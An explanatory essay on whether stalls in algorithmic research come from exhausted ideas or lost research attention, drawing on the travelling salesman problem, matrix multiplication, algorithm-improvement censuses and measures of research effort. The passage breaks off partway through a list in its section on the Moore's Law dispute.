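# Why algorithmic fields stall: telling lost research attention from exhausted ideas

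## The two explanations and what each one claims

A stall is a lasting fall in the rate at which the fastest known algorithms for a problem improve. There are two competing explanations for why a field stalls. Under the exhaustion explanation, the field slowed because few or no ideas remain, or because those that remain are very hard to find. Under the attention explanation, it slowed because it lost researchers, money or interest while there were still ideas that could be found.

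The travelling salesman problem is a long-standing example. It asks for the shortest route that visits each of n cities once and returns to the start. Fifteen cities already allow more than 87 billion routes, by Quanta Magazine's count, so trying them all is impractical for more than a small number of cities. In 1962 Richard Bellman, and independently Michael Held and Richard Karp, published a faster method. It relies on the fact that any opening stretch of the shortest route must itself be the shortest path through the cities it covers, given where it starts and ends. The algorithm therefore finds the shortest path through every possible subset of cities, using the results for small subsets to solve larger ones. There are 2ⁿ subsets, and the algorithm takes about n²2ⁿ steps, or some 7 million for fifteen cities.

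Nobody has since lowered the base of 2. *TSP Escapes the O(2ⁿn²) Curse* (2024) presented the first improvement in sixty years, but the saving is too small to lower the base. In November 2026, Miyamoto's *Faster Quantum Algorithms for TSP and More* still listed no algorithm for ordinary computers that runs in cⁿ time for any c below 2. Lowering the base to 1.9 would cut the work for 100 cities by a factor of about 170.

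Both explanations fit this record, which has been flat since 1962. Dallant and Kozma (2026), in *Improved space-time tradeoff for TSP via extremal set systems*, call a base below 2 a "notorious open problem", which suggests that many capable people have tried and failed. Progress has come in special cases. Björklund's algorithm needs 1.657ⁿ steps when it only has to decide whether a round trip exists on a given road network, and in 2026 Koana and Kumabe reached 1.9133ⁿ for networks of one-way roads.

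A related question gives the attention explanation some support. An algorithm can save memory by taking more time, and if it uses about Sⁿ memory and Tⁿ time, a smaller product S × T means a better tradeoff. The best known product was 4 until 2010, when Koivisto and Parviainen lowered it to about 3.93. It stayed there for sixteen years, until Dallant and Kozma got it below 3.572 using a question in combinatorics that, as far as they could tell, few people had researched. A separate group working at the same time reached 3.1861. Ideas on the memory question had therefore not run out during those sixteen years. This is encouraging for the main question, but it is not evidence that a base below 2 exists.

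### Upper bounds, lower bounds and headroom

The running time of an algorithm is the number of basic steps it takes in the worst case, as a function of the size of its input. Sorting a list shows how researchers bound it from both sides. Mergesort splits the list in half, sorts each half in the same way, and merges the halves by repeatedly comparing their front items. Eight items take at most 17 comparisons: 4 to sort the pairs, 6 to merge pairs into fours, and 7 for the last merge. A list of n items takes about log₂ n rounds of merging, each with fewer than n comparisons, so the total is roughly n log₂ n. This is an upper bound, the running time the best known algorithm achieves.

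A lower bound is the time that any algorithm provably needs, including algorithms nobody has invented yet. Eight items can be arranged in 40,320 orders, and a sorting method has to tell them all apart. Each comparison has two possible outcomes, so 15 comparisons can distinguish at most 2¹⁵ = 32,768 orders, and every method needs at least 16. For n items, the same argument gives a lower bound of log₂(n!) comparisons, which is close to n log₂ n when the list is long. The best known algorithms come close to this bound, so there is almost no headroom, which is the gap between the best known algorithm and the best possible one.

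This argument covers only algorithms that learn about the items by comparing them. An algorithm that reads the digits of the numbers can sometimes do better. Many lower bounds have a similar condition, which is worth checking before calling a field finished.

A lower bound can show that a record has stopped improving because it is already optimal. In March 2003 Keld Helsgaun found a tour of 24,978 places in Sweden that was 855,597 units long. Nobody found a shorter one, but that alone didn't prove that none existed. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* describes how researchers used the equivalent of about 85 years of computer time to rule out shorter tours, until their lower bound also reached 855,597 in May 2004. Those bounds concern the length of one tour rather than an algorithm's running time, but the same logic applies.

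Nobody has proved, or appears close to proving, that the general travelling salesman problem needs exponential time. A proof would settle P versus NP, the open question of whether every problem with quickly checkable answers is also quick to solve. The open-problem listing *Solve weighted TSP in O((2-ε)^n)* rules out algorithms whose exponent grows more slowly than n, unless the Exponential Time Hypothesis fails. That hypothesis is a widely used assumption about 3-SAT, the task of satisfying a long list of simple logical conditions at once. Even if the hypothesis is true, an algorithm whose running time grows like 1.5^n could still exist.

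The hypothesis is now in doubt. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each announced algorithms that would refute it, and three specialists are facilitating an independent examination, according to Eurasia Review. One of them, Ryan Williams, had long been sceptical of the hypothesis, The News International reports in *AI models challenge one of Computer Science's biggest assumptions*. A limit that rests on an unproved assumption is weaker evidence that ideas are exhausted than a limit that has been proved.

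### Three meanings of exhaustion

People who say a field has run out of ideas may mean any of three things, and the differences matter much for what happens next.

A hard limit is a level of performance that no algorithm for the problem can exceed. Comparison sorting has such a limit, so more research cannot produce an algorithm that beats it.

Rising difficulty means that each improvement takes more research than the last. It implies no hard limit, and progress continues as long as somebody funds it. Clancy's *Are ideas getting harder to find?* reviews the evidence across technology and science, including the finding by the economist Nicholas Bloom and co-authors that the research effort behind each doubling of transistor counts has grown nearly twentyfold. Clancy finds that, with few exceptions, steady proportional progress takes ever more research. He also warns that changes in research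 institutions could produce the same pattern.

Technique exhaustion means that one method can't be improved further, though better methods may remain undiscovered. The 1962 dynamic programming algorithm for the travelling salesman problem looks like such a case. *An Invitation to "Fine-grained Complexity of NP-Complete Problems"* (2026) notes a proof that no faster algorithm for the problem exists in a model that captures, to some extent, algorithms of that type. The proof doesn't rule out a faster algorithm that uses another method. Techniques can also be exhausted quickly. In the same year that the new approach to memory reached a product of 3.1861, Andoni and colleagues showed, according to Miyamoto, that it can never get below 3.1818.

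Matrix multiplication has gone through technique exhaustion and may now have reached a hard limit as well. Researchers measure progress by an exponent, ω, where multiplying two n × n matrices takes about n to the power ω operations. The schoolbook method gives 3. Volker Strassen reached 2.81 in 1969, and Coppersmith and Winograd published 2.3755 in 1990. Over more than three decades, later papers lowered that by only about 0.004, to 2.371177. Li (2026), in *Semidirect sums of tensors and the matrix multiplication exponent*, explains that these papers all refined one technique, the laser method, applied to one family of algebraic objects. In 2015 Ambainis, Filmus and Le Gall proved that even a broad generalisation of this approach could not get below 2.3078.

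In 2026, OpenAI released a proof that ω is at most 2.25. Li traces the gain to a single new lemma. Applying the lemma once to the object that Strassen studied in 1987 gives 2.322, which is already better than any bound the laser method had achieved since then. Other researchers have confirmed the 2.25 bound with their own proofs. *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (2026) proves it over every field of numbers, and *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (2026) constructs an explicit algorithm. The laser method was more or less exhausted when the curve became nearly flat, but further progress on the problem was still possible.

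In November OpenAI went further and claimed that no algorithm can beat 2.25. If the proof holds, the curve will stay flat. This claim needs more caution than the upper bound does. A report on the Russian site iXBT, *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026), attributes the manuscript to an unnamed internal model. The machine-checked version covers only calculations without division, and at the time of publication nobody had announced an independent review.

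### Four meanings of lost attention

The simplest form of lost attention is a fall in the number of researchers. Older specialists retire, students choose other topics, and fewer people produce fewer improvements even if each works as well as before.

A field can also keep the same number of researchers while they become less able or less willing to take risks. Bhattacharya and Packalen argue in *Stagnation and Scientific Incentives* (2020) that science as a whole has this problem because judging scientists by citations rewards safe work. Caution may also matter on a single problem. In July 2026 OpenAI announced a proof of the cycle double cover conjecture, a question about networks that had been open for some fifty years. In his first assessment, reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra reportedly solves a 50-year-old math problem*, the mathematician Thomas Bloom thought that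 the proof "could have been discovered in the 1980s". He suspects that people tried the natural approach, watched it fail as they had expected, and moved on. Yet Noga Alon told Howlett (2026), in *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture*, that the conjecture had received considerable attention over the years. If both are right, counting the researchers who worked on the conjecture would not have revealed what was missing.

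Funding can disappear for reasons unrelated to results. *Scientific slowdown is not inevitable* (Works in Progress, 2022) attributes the decline of the large industrial laboratories of the mid-twentieth century to antitrust enforcement, competitors' ability to copy their ideas, and the growth of universities. According to the article, these causes were largely unrelated to whether the laboratories were still producing useful work.

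Finally, demand can fall because the existing algorithms are good enough. Three months after Helsgaun found his Swedish tour, researchers knew that no other tour could be even 0.01 percent shorter. A delivery company with tours of that quality has little reason to pay for a better worst-case exponent. The new matrix multiplication bound will not speed up any computer either. Such a field may still have ideas that hardly anyone outside the theory community would pay to find.

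### Why the two explanations are entangled

Researchers prefer problems that look promising, so the effort a field receives depends on how promising it looks. Effort is therefore endogenous, which mixes cause and effect. Suppose a field slows down for any reason. Students and funders notice and go elsewhere. With fewer people working on it, the field produces even fewer results and looks even more finished to the next student who considers it. Bhattacharya and Packalen call the belief in vanishing ideas self-fulfilling for this reason. They add that the few who stay find it harder to get money because their projects now seem less feasible.

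Both explanations therefore predict a drop in researchers alongside a drop in results. Knowing which came first is of limited help, because good researchers may leave a field when they see that its ideas are running out, well before results stop improving. The departures would then come first even though exhausted ideas caused the stall.

In 1894 the physicist Albert Michelson said that the more important laws of physics had all been discovered, shortly before physicists developed relativity and quantum mechanics. Bhattacharya and Packalen use this episode to argue against the exhaustion explanation. It shows that experts can be badly wrong about how much remains to be discovered, but people remember such remarks because they turned out wrong, and don't collect the cases in which a specialist correctly called a topic finished.

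The two explanations also require different evidence to refute. A new algorithm proves that at least one idea remained. Only a lower bound can prove that none did, so after years without a new algorithm, a believer in the attention explanation can always reply that people did not try hard enough. A late discovery does not prove that the problem was neglected, either. Researchers kept publishing on matrix multiplication throughout its slow decades, but the improvements all came from the same technique. The field had exhausted that technique and had given too little attention to others, so each explanation was partly right.

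### What the answer means for AI forecasts

AI software progress means improving the algorithms that train and run AI systems, so that the same performance takes less computing. A forecaster who expects AI systems to take over this research has to estimate what a very large increase in effort would achieve. It would achieve nothing if the field has reached a hard limit, but it could achieve a great deal quickly if the field stalled for lack of people. If improvements are getting harder to find, the result depends on whether total effort grows faster than the effort each improvement requires. If the existing techniques are exhausted, it depends on whether automated researchers can invent new methods or only refine old ones. The 2.25 bound is evidence that AI developers can now produce new methods, though it is one success on a problem with a clear target.

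Whether stalls in older fields are good precedents for AI software depends on what caused them. AI research in 2026 has no shortage of money or interest, so if older fields stalled because people left, their history is poor evidence that AI software will stall too. If they stalled while effort held steady or grew, their history is a more serious warning.

Someone judging a field should first confirm that it has stalled, since a problem can stall on one measure and advance on another, as the travelling salesman problem did. The next step is to check the headroom, which is the gap between the upper and lower bounds. If the bounds already meet, there is nothing left to explain. If they don't, the next step is to measure how much research the field received over time, and then to estimate how much of the slowdown came from lost effort and how much from rising difficulty. Publication records can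 help show whether the researchers who stayed became more cautious. Because effort depends partly on how many ideas are left, the most informative evidence comes from natural experiments, in which effort changed for unrelated reasons. These steps should come before any forecast of what automated researchers would achieve.

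## Confirming the stall and measuring how much room is left

Whether a field has stalled depends partly on how progress is measured. Theorists usually use asymptotic running time, which describes how the number of steps in the worst case grows with the input size n, ignoring constant multipliers. They write O(n²) for an algorithm whose steps grow at most in proportion to n², whether it takes 3n² steps or 300n². This measure doesn't depend on hardware or typical inputs, so it can fairly compare an algorithm from 1955 with one from 2015. Lower bounds use the same units, so comparing them with the best known algorithm shows how much room for improvement could remain. But a program can become fifty times faster without any change in its growth rate, so a field can look stalled by this measure when it isn't.

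Engineers more often time programs on fixed test cases. Sherry and Thompson, in *Measuring the Pace of Innovation*, cite a production-planning model that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 and took about a minute in 2003. Faster processors contributed a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms about 43,000. But repairing inefficient code also improves timings, so a performance curve can keep rising for years after researchers stop producing new ideas. *True Stories of Algorithmic Improvement* describes thousandfold speedups from repairing routines in scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library. In another case, a Facebook method for estimating how close a user is to each friend went from O(n⁴) to O(n²) after a little thought, which cuts the work by a factor of about 250,000 for someone with 500 friends.

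Ratings are harder to interpret. A chess program's rating depends on its results against other players, and it reflects the hardware as well as the algorithm. Strong programs mostly draw with each other, so a real improvement may barely change the rating. Nobody has verified what perfect chess play is, so a rating also can't show how much room for improvement is left.

### Sherry and Thompson's census

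In *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, Sherry and Thompson (2021) provide the broadest evidence of a slowdown. They picked 11 areas of computer science from the syllabuses of 20 leading universities and, where one existed, took a textbook from each area for every decade since the 1960s. They identified 113 algorithm families, or sets of algorithms that solve the same problem, from these 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers. They count an algorithm as an improvement only if it gives exact answers and lowers the family's worst-case asymptotic running time. Memory savings and gains from spreading the same work over several processors don't count.

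The maximum subarray problem shows how the count works. The task is to find the unbroken stretch with the largest sum in a list of positive and negative numbers. Ulf Grenander proposed the problem in 1977 with an O(n³) method and soon improved it to O(n²). Michael Shamos then reached O(n log n), and Jay Kadane reached O(n) in 1982. David Gries published another O(n) algorithm later that year, which Sherry and Thompson left out because it was no faster by their measure. Every algorithm has to read all n numbers, so none can improve on O(n), and the family reached that limit after five years and three improvements.

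Around half of the 113 families showed little or no improvement, while 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year on average, usually because a polynomial-time algorithm replaced an exponential one. Gains were much larger for larger inputs. The median family improved by 6% a year for inputs of a thousand items, 15% for a million and 28% for a billion, so someone who works only with small inputs sees much slower progress.

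The share of known algorithm families that improved in a given decade peaked at 33% in the 1970s and had fallen to 7% by the 2010s. The exact peak depends on the list of families. Sherry and Thompson report 34% in their text, and their earlier draft, with 128 families, gave 30%. These differences are much smaller than the fall to 7%.

This fall applies to the families as a group. Improvements are so rare that a flat record for a single family is weak evidence of a stall. The census has only 163 improvements to 113 original algorithms over some eight decades. Sherry and Thompson estimate that a cubic-time family had a 1.55% chance per year of moving to quadratic time. At that rate, about 73% of such families would go twenty years without doing so.

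The decade count can also hide a stall, because it treats every asymptotic improvement alike. Lowering the matrix multiplication exponent in the fourth decimal place counts as much as moving from exponential to polynomial time. When calculating annual growth rates, Sherry and Thompson instead set the gain to zero if a family went from one exponential running time to another, since both are impractical for large inputs. A travelling salesman algorithm with a base of 1.9 would therefore add to the decade count but not to the growth rate.

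Sherry and Thompson do not claim to know what caused the decline. Some algorithms may already have been optimal, or researchers may have made the easy discoveries first. Researchers may also have moved from exact algorithms to approximate ones, though Sherry and Thompson note that slow progress on exact algorithms could have caused that shift.

### Checking the same families against lower bounds

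Emily Liu's MIT master's thesis, *A Metastudy of Algorithm Lower Bounds* (2021), which Thompson supervised, tested whether the slowdown came from problems that were already solved as well as possible. Liu searched the literature for the best lower bound on each of the 113 families and divided the upper bound by it. For example, a family with an O(n⁴) algorithm and a lower bound proportional to n² has a gap of n².

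For 64% of the families, the two bounds differed by no more than a constant factor, which makes the best known algorithm asymptotically optimal. Another 15% had a gap smaller than n. Only four families had room for an exponential improvement. Liu concluded that the slowdown might be a sign of success.

The 15% leave more room for improvement than they seem to. By Liu's definitions, they include matrix multiplication, because the only lower bound in her table is the time needed to read the matrices. When the best known exponent was about 2.37, the gap between the upper and lower bounds for multiplying two matrices with 10,000 rows and columns was a factor of about 30, ignoring constants. OpenAI's 2026 bound of 2.25 reduced that gap by a factor of about three.

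#### Matrix chain multiplication

A proof has settled the matrix chain multiplication problem, which is to find the order of multiplying a chain of matrices that takes the least work. The order doesn't affect the result. Suppose A is a 6 × 5 matrix, B is 5 × 8, and C is 8 × 4. Multiplying A by B first takes 6 × 5 × 8 = 240 scalar multiplications, and multiplying the result by C takes another 192, for a total of 432. Multiplying B by C first takes 160, and multiplying A by the result takes another 120, for a total of 280.

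The number of possible orders grows exponentially with the length of the chain. In 1973 Sadashiva Godbole used dynamic programming, the technique behind the 1962 travelling salesman algorithm, to avoid checking them all. His method finds the order that needs the least arithmetic for every stretch of neighbouring matrices, starting with the shortest stretches. A chain of n matrices has about n²/2 stretches, and each can be split in at most n places, so the method takes O(n³) steps. T. C. Hu and M. T. Shing reached O(n log n) in 1981 by recasting the problem as cutting polygons into triangles.

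In 1991 Prakash Ramanan proved that nobody can improve on that growth rate, because the lower bound is also proportional to n log n. Another team gave a more direct proof in 1995. The field had therefore reached its limit ten years before anyone could prove it. An observer in 1990 would have seen a flat curve and a gap between the known bounds, just as in a neglected field.

#### Edit distance

The question of how fast edit distance can be computed is settled only if an unproved assumption holds. Edit distance is the smallest number of single-letter changes that turn one text into another. HUMPTY becomes DUMPTY with one change, and PREDICTION becomes PREDILECTION with two. Biologists use the same calculation to compare DNA sequences. In 1968, Taras Vintsyuk published an algorithm that fills in a grid. Each cell holds the distance between the opening letters of one text and those of the other,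 and is computed from three neighbours, so two texts of n letters take O(n²) steps. Later researchers saved no more than logarithmic factors.

In 2015 two teams proved that no algorithm can do substantially better if the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH) is true. SETH is about satisfiability (SAT), the general form of 3-SAT, which allows longer logical conditions. Trying every assignment of true and false to N variables takes about 2ᴺ steps. Roughly, SETH is the hypothesis that no algorithm can lower the base of 2 when conditions can involve many variables.

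The proof turns a SAT problem into an edit distance problem:

1. Split the variables into two halves, each with 2^(N/2) possible assignments.
2. Write all the assignments for one half into one long text, and those for the other half into a second text. The encoding makes the distance between the texts fall below a threshold exactly when some pair of assignments meets every condition.
3. Compute the edit distance. Each text is about 2^(N/2) letters long, so a quadratic algorithm takes about 2ᴺ steps, which is no better than trying every assignment.

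An edit distance algorithm with an exponent of 1.9 would solve SAT in about 2^(0.95N) steps, or 1.93ᴺ, which would disprove SETH. A lower bound that depends on an unproved assumption such as SETH is called a conditional lower bound.

The condition has mattered more since October 2026. The algorithms that OpenAI and Anthropic announced would, if they survive examination, refute both SETH and the weaker Exponential Time Hypothesis, because SETH implies the weaker hypothesis. Edit distance would then have only its older lower bounds, which Liu lists as n log n. For texts of a million letters, n² is about 50,000 times n log n. A faster SAT algorithm would remove the best reason to believe that no faster edit distance algorithm exists, but it would not provide one, because the proof works only in the other direction.

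#### How firm the 64% is

According to Liu, 15% of the lower bounds depend on a conjecture. Her table marks sixteen families as NP-hard or NP-complete, so a polynomial-time algorithm for any of them would give one for every problem with quickly checkable answers. She counts all sixteen as having matching bounds. That puts the travelling salesman problem among the 64%, even though nobody has ruled out an algorithm whose exponential running time has a base below 2. The usual assumption that P and NP differ rules out only polynomial-time algorithms for these problems. It doesn't show that they need exponential time, let alone a particular base. Without the sixteen families, the optimal share falls to about 50%.

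Elsewhere, the table makes the field look less finished than it probably is. For longest common subsequence, a close relative of edit distance, it lists only the trivial lower bound, the time needed to read the input. But Künnemann proves in *Tight(er) Bounds for Similarity Measures, Smoothed Approximation and Broadcasting* that a substantially faster algorithm would also refute SETH. Liu used only two conjectures, while Algorithm Wiki, the online database that accompanies the census, lists five hypotheses for lower bounds. One of them concerns finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network, a problem for which Liu recorded a lower bound far below the best algorithm's running time. A family without a matching bound may have room for a faster algorithm, or researchers may not yet have proved that it has none.

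A published version of the study might settle some of these questions, but none appears to exist yet. Algorithm Wiki's *Research* page still lists a follow-up by Liu and four co-authors, *How close are algorithms to being optimal?*, as a working paper. Members of the same MIT group now give different figures for the result. *How fast are algorithms reducing the demands on memory?* (Rome, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) repeats the figure of 64%, while *The Impact of Approximation on Algorithmic Progress* (Li, Lynch and colleagues, May 2026) reports that around half of the problems were optimal. The later paper doesn't explain the difference, so it is safer to treat the finished share as somewhere between half and two-thirds.

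### Correcting the slowdown for finished problems

A finished family can't improve, however many people work on it. The fall from 33% to 7% therefore combines a drop in the number of families that could still improve with a drop in the rate at which those families improved. Only the second drop needs to be explained by effort or difficulty.

If 64% of families could not improve in the 2010s, all the gains came from the other 36%, and the rate among them was 7 ÷ 36, or about 19%. If half of the families could not improve, the rate among the rest was 14%.

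The 19% figure assumes that all 64% were finished before the decade began. A family counts as finished from the date of its best algorithm, not the date of the proof, so edit distance was finished long before 2015. A family that reached its optimum during the 2010s was still open at the start of the decade, and counting it as open would lower the corrected rate. The calculation also assumes that no gains came from families that Liu calls optimal. This may be wrong for the NP-hard families, because a lower exponential base counts as an improvement in the census.

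Unproved limits could instead raise the corrected rate. If the 15% of families with small gaps were also finished, only 21% could still have improved, and the corrected rate would be 33%, the same as the uncorrected rate for the 1970s. That case is extreme, but it shows how much the rate depends on families whose status nobody knows. The rate is also sensitive because only about eight families improved (7% of 113). Three more would move it to about 27%, and three fewer to about 12%.

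The 1970s figure needs the same correction, since some families were already finished by then. Mergesort, for example, dates from 1945 and is optimal for sorting by comparison. Liu doesn't report how many families were finished before 1970, so the table below uses three assumed values. The last two columns show how far the rate among unfinished families fell between the 1970s and the 2010s.

| Share finished before the 1970s | Corrected rate in the 1970s | Fall if 64% were finished by the 2010s | Fall if 50% were finished by the 2010s |
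|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 33% | 1.7-fold | 2.4-fold |
| 20% | 41% | 2.1-fold | 2.9-fold |
| 40% | 55% | 2.8-fold | 3.9-fold |

In every row, finished problems account for some, but not all, of the uncorrected 4.7-fold fall. Comparing 33% with 19% would exaggerate their role, because it corrects only the later decade. Someone with the full data could replace the guesses in the first column by dating the last improvement in each optimal family. The remaining fall could come from lost attention or rising difficulty, and these data can't be used to separate the two.

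### What worst-case bounds leave out

Constant factors are the most obvious omission. Sherry and Thompson checked them by reconstructing the actual number of steps for the first and last algorithms in 65% of the families. The improvements were nearly the same size with constants as without them, so lower growth rates did not generally bring much larger constants. Matrix multiplication is a known exception, since the algorithms with the lowest exponents are too cumbersome to use. Neither the check nor the census covers progress within a finished family, such as halving the constant in a linear-time algorithm.

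Worst-case analysis can also miss progress on easier inputs. The convex hull of a set of points is the shape a rubber band would make around them. In 1986 David Kirkpatrick and Raimund Seidel published an algorithm that finds it in O(n log k) steps, where k is the number of corners on the hull. They did so even though Liu lists a lower bound of n log n from 1975, which suggests that there was little left to do. For a million points with 16 corners, the logarithmic factor drops from about 20 to 4. The worst case, in which every point is a corner, is unchanged. Sherry and Thompson had to make special assumptions to fit such algorithms into their growth rates.

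Researchers have developed other standards of optimality. The most demanding, which Rozhon describes in *instance optimality*, requires a single algorithm to be the best on every input. This is often impossible. If the task is to find a duplicate in a list, some algorithm will happen to compare the two equal items first, but no single algorithm can do that on every list. *Tight Better-Than-Worst-Case Bounds for Element Distinctness and Set Intersection* (2025) describes a weaker standard that ignores the order of the input, which removes this advantage. Kirkpatrick and Seidel's convex hull algorithm is optimal by that standard. Even so, *Tight Adaptive Bounds for Convex Hulls* (2025) gives new bounds for the problem, half a century after the worst case was settled.

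Algorithms can also get faster on average inputs after their worst-case time has stopped improving. Finding a word in a text takes linear time in the worst case, and algorithms have achieved this for decades. *Designing optimal- and fast-on-average pattern matching algorithms* (2016) tested new methods on random texts made of two letters. When both letters were equally common, the new methods were faster than the older algorithms for every four-letter pattern. When one letter was rare, they were still faster with a few exceptions, including two patterns on which an older algorithm beat one of them.

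A fall in exact results may partly reflect a shift in research toward approximate algorithms, which matter most where exact answers take too long to compute. Finding the best tour of one set of 85,900 stops took 136 years of processor time, according to Li and colleagues, while an approximate method can handle up to 100,000 stops in minutes and guarantees a tour at most 1.5 times as long as the shortest. In their survey of 118 problems, exact algorithms for single processors peaked in the 1970s and parallel algorithms in the 1980s, while approximation is still growing. Approximation brought significant asymptotic gains for about a fifth of the problems, but only 8–12% gained in each decade since the 1970s, which is too few to make up for the missing exact results.

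Both explanations have some support in the case of memory use. Rome and colleagues found that nearly 80% of problem families had never improved in memory use. Much of this stall reflects a lack of room to improve, since 84% of families already need no more working memory than an amount proportional to the input. But only 14% of the papers that introduced new algorithms analysed memory. Rome and colleagues name ten families that they expect to improve once researchers focus on them. If they are right, a lack of attention explains why those ten have stalled.

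The choice of problems also affects the result. As Liu points out, problems that reach textbooks have probably been studied more than others, so a larger share of them should be finished. Her 64% is therefore a poor estimate for newer or more obscure problems. Sherry and Thompson also exclude most special cases, where much of the recent progress on the travelling salesman problem occurred. When a researcher moves from an old textbook problem to a new variant, the count misses their work on the variant, even if they are as productive as before.

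Lower bounds give almost no guidance in some fields, such as SAT and integer programming, which looks for the best solution in whole numbers. Both problems are NP-hard, so researchers don't expect an algorithm that is fast on every input. But solvers have become much faster on the inputs that companies and engineers care about, and no useful lower bound limits how much faster they can get. The best available check is to run old and new solvers on the same computer, using a broad set of problems that the developers did not tune them for. This can show whether progress has slowed, but not how much improvement is still possible.

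## Measuring how much research a field receives

Finished problems account for only part of the slowdown in algorithms. Lost attention can explain the rest only if research effort fell. Nobody directly records how much work people put into the field each year, so researchers use substitutes, such as the number of authors, the money spent or the number of experiments run, and one of these can rise while another falls.

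### Authors and papers

In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) compared effort with progress in several areas of software, including two older fields, SAT solvers and linear programming. Linear programming looks for the best plan when all costs and limits are weighted sums. They measured effort by counting the people who wrote papers on each subject in OpenAlex, a database that labels scholarly papers by topic. Someone who wrote five papers on SAT in a year counts once.

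For each field, they report the growth rate of efficiency and the ratio of that rate to the growth rate of the number of authors. Multiplying the doubling time of efficiency by this ratio gives the doubling time of the number of authors. For SAT solvers, efficiency doubled every 2 years and the ratio is 4.17, so the number of authors doubled about every 8.3 years. The efficiency figures are rough, but the ratio was calculated from the same figures, so their errors cancel.

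| Field | Period | Efficiency doubled every | Efficiency growth ÷ author growth | Authors doubled every |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT solvers | 1997–2018 | 2 years | 4.17 | 8.3 years |
| Linear programming | 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 1.51 | 9.5 years |
| Reinforcement learning | 2015–2019 | 11 months | 1.66 | 18 months |
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 9 months | 1.45 | 13 months |

By this measure, the number of authors grew nearly sixfold in SAT and more than fourfold in linear programming over the period. Neither field shows a loss of researchers up to 2018.

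The count's main weakness is that a topic label can cover people who use a method as well as people who improve it. A paper that uses linear programming to schedule nurses may have the same label as one that makes the solver faster. Better solvers attract more users, so the number of authors could keep rising after most people who improve solvers have left. The count also gives a student who helped with one paper the same weight as a specialist who works on nothing else. Counting only people who publish on the subject repeatedly, in journals and conferences devoted to algorithms, would reduce both problems.

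Counting papers instead of authors often gives a similar trend. According to Clancy, the number of scientific papers grew rapidly over the last century, mostly because the number of authors grew. Papers per author were very stable during the twentieth century and have risen slightly since, so recent paper counts may overstate the growth in effort. Paper counts also mix effort with results. If a field runs out of publishable ideas, its researchers will publish less even if they work as hard as before, and the drop will look like lost attention.

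### Money, developers and competition entries

Economists often estimate research effort from spending. In their work on transistors, Bloom and co-authors divided research spending by scientists' wages to get the "effective number of researchers". In Clancy's example, an industry spends $20 million in 1950, when a scientist earns $20,000, and $80 million in 2000, when a scientist earns $80,000. The effective number is 1,000 in both years. If half the money goes on salaries, the industry employs 500 scientists each time. The other half grows from $10 million to $40 million, which in constant prices buys about four times as much equipment. The effective number can therefore stay flat even when researchers have much more equipment.

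Spending can also overstate effort. If a funder doubles its budget for a subject with few specialists, some of the money will raise their pay instead of buying more research. Grant records are also a weaker measure in theoretical computer science, where many researchers need little besides a university salary. And if researchers relabel algorithms projects as AI because funders prefer AI, the records will show a fall in algorithms funding even though the work hasn't changed.

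For practical solvers, the number of developers is a better measure of research effort, because a small team can produce much of the progress. But companies that sell solvers rarely publish how many of their staff work on algorithms. Open-source projects list their contributors, but many of them fix bugs or write documentation. When one member of a five-person core team leaves, the count falls by 20%, though the team may have lost far more or far less than a fifth of its ability to make progress.

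Competition entries are easy to count, but ten SAT solvers in a contest may all be small modifications of the same earlier winner. A dominant program may also discourage other teams from entering, and the number of entries would then fall even if those teams continued their research outside the competition.

### Experiments on Stockfish

For Stockfish, an open-source chess engine, Erdil and colleagues instead used the number of tests completed per day, averaged over the previous 30 days. Contributors propose changes to the engine, and volunteers' computers test them by playing games on a shared platform called Fishtest. The average number of daily tests grew by 23% a year.

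Test counts are available daily and include failed attempts and work by amateurs who never publish a paper. But they depend on computing power as well as human work, so cheaper computers can raise the count even if contributors have no more ideas than before. A test of one adjusted number also counts as much as a test of a new search method. The count can also be too low, because detecting an improvement half as large takes about four times as many games, so the same computers complete fewer tests as gains shrink.

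A useful measure of effort should help to predict progress. To test this one, Erdil and colleagues fitted two models of Stockfish's progress, one in which effort had no influence and one in which it could. The model with effort fitted better, with a p-value of about 0.004. When they fitted both models to the first 80% of the data, the one with effort made the remaining 20% about 16 times as probable as the other did. The same comparison for the whole US economy, using Bloom and co-authors' count of researchers, gave a p-value of 0.13, which is too high to show that the number of researchers had any influence on productivity.

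Even the Stockfish result doesn't show that more tests caused faster progress, since volunteers may donate more computer time when the engine is improving quickly. Erdil and colleagues had only one long-run rate of progress for each of SAT and linear programming, so they could not check the author counts in this way. They warn that their results are sensitive to the choice of measure.

### Narrow and broad counts

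A narrow count of research effort in computer chess would include only people who work on the leading engines, while a broad one would include everyone who researches game-playing programs. Erdil and colleagues see a case for both, but in a new field the two counts can give very different growth rates. A project that grows from 5 people to 50 has grown tenfold, even if all the newcomers came from a wider field that stayed at 1,000.

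In an older field, a narrow count of its specialists can fall while useful research increases elsewhere. The chess program Stockfish made its largest jump in playing strength in 2020, when it adopted a small neural network to evaluate positions. People outside chess had done much of the research that made neural networks useful, and a count of chess programmers would miss all of their work. Likewise, a count of travelling salesman specialists would leave out the combinatorics behind Dallant and Kozma's better tradeoff between time and memory.

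Broad counts err the other way by including work that could never help. Bloom and co-authors wanted to study the falling price of light but gave up because they didn't know how to combine research on generators, compact fluorescent bulbs and LEDs into one series.

The best option is to report both the number of specialists and the number of researchers in adjoining fields. If both fell, effort probably fell too. If only the number of specialists fell, whether effort fell depends on how much the field uses ideas from those adjoining fields. One way to estimate this is to check how many of the last ten or so improvements relied on outside ideas.

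### The dispute over Moore's Law

The rise in research effort behind each transistor doubling, which Bloom and co-authors put at more than 18-fold since the early 1970s, depends heavily on who counts as a researcher, as Guzey, Rischel and colleagues (2021) argue in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*. Guzey and colleagues reduce it in four steps:

1. Leave out research on anything other than semiconductors, which made up only about 10% of Intel's patents in the 2010s. Bloom and co-authors had made this adjustment themselves, and it lowers the increase to 8-fold.
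2. Suppose that semiconductor researchers now work on twice as many applications, including solar cells and sensors. Only half of them then count towards denser chips, and the increase is 4-fold.
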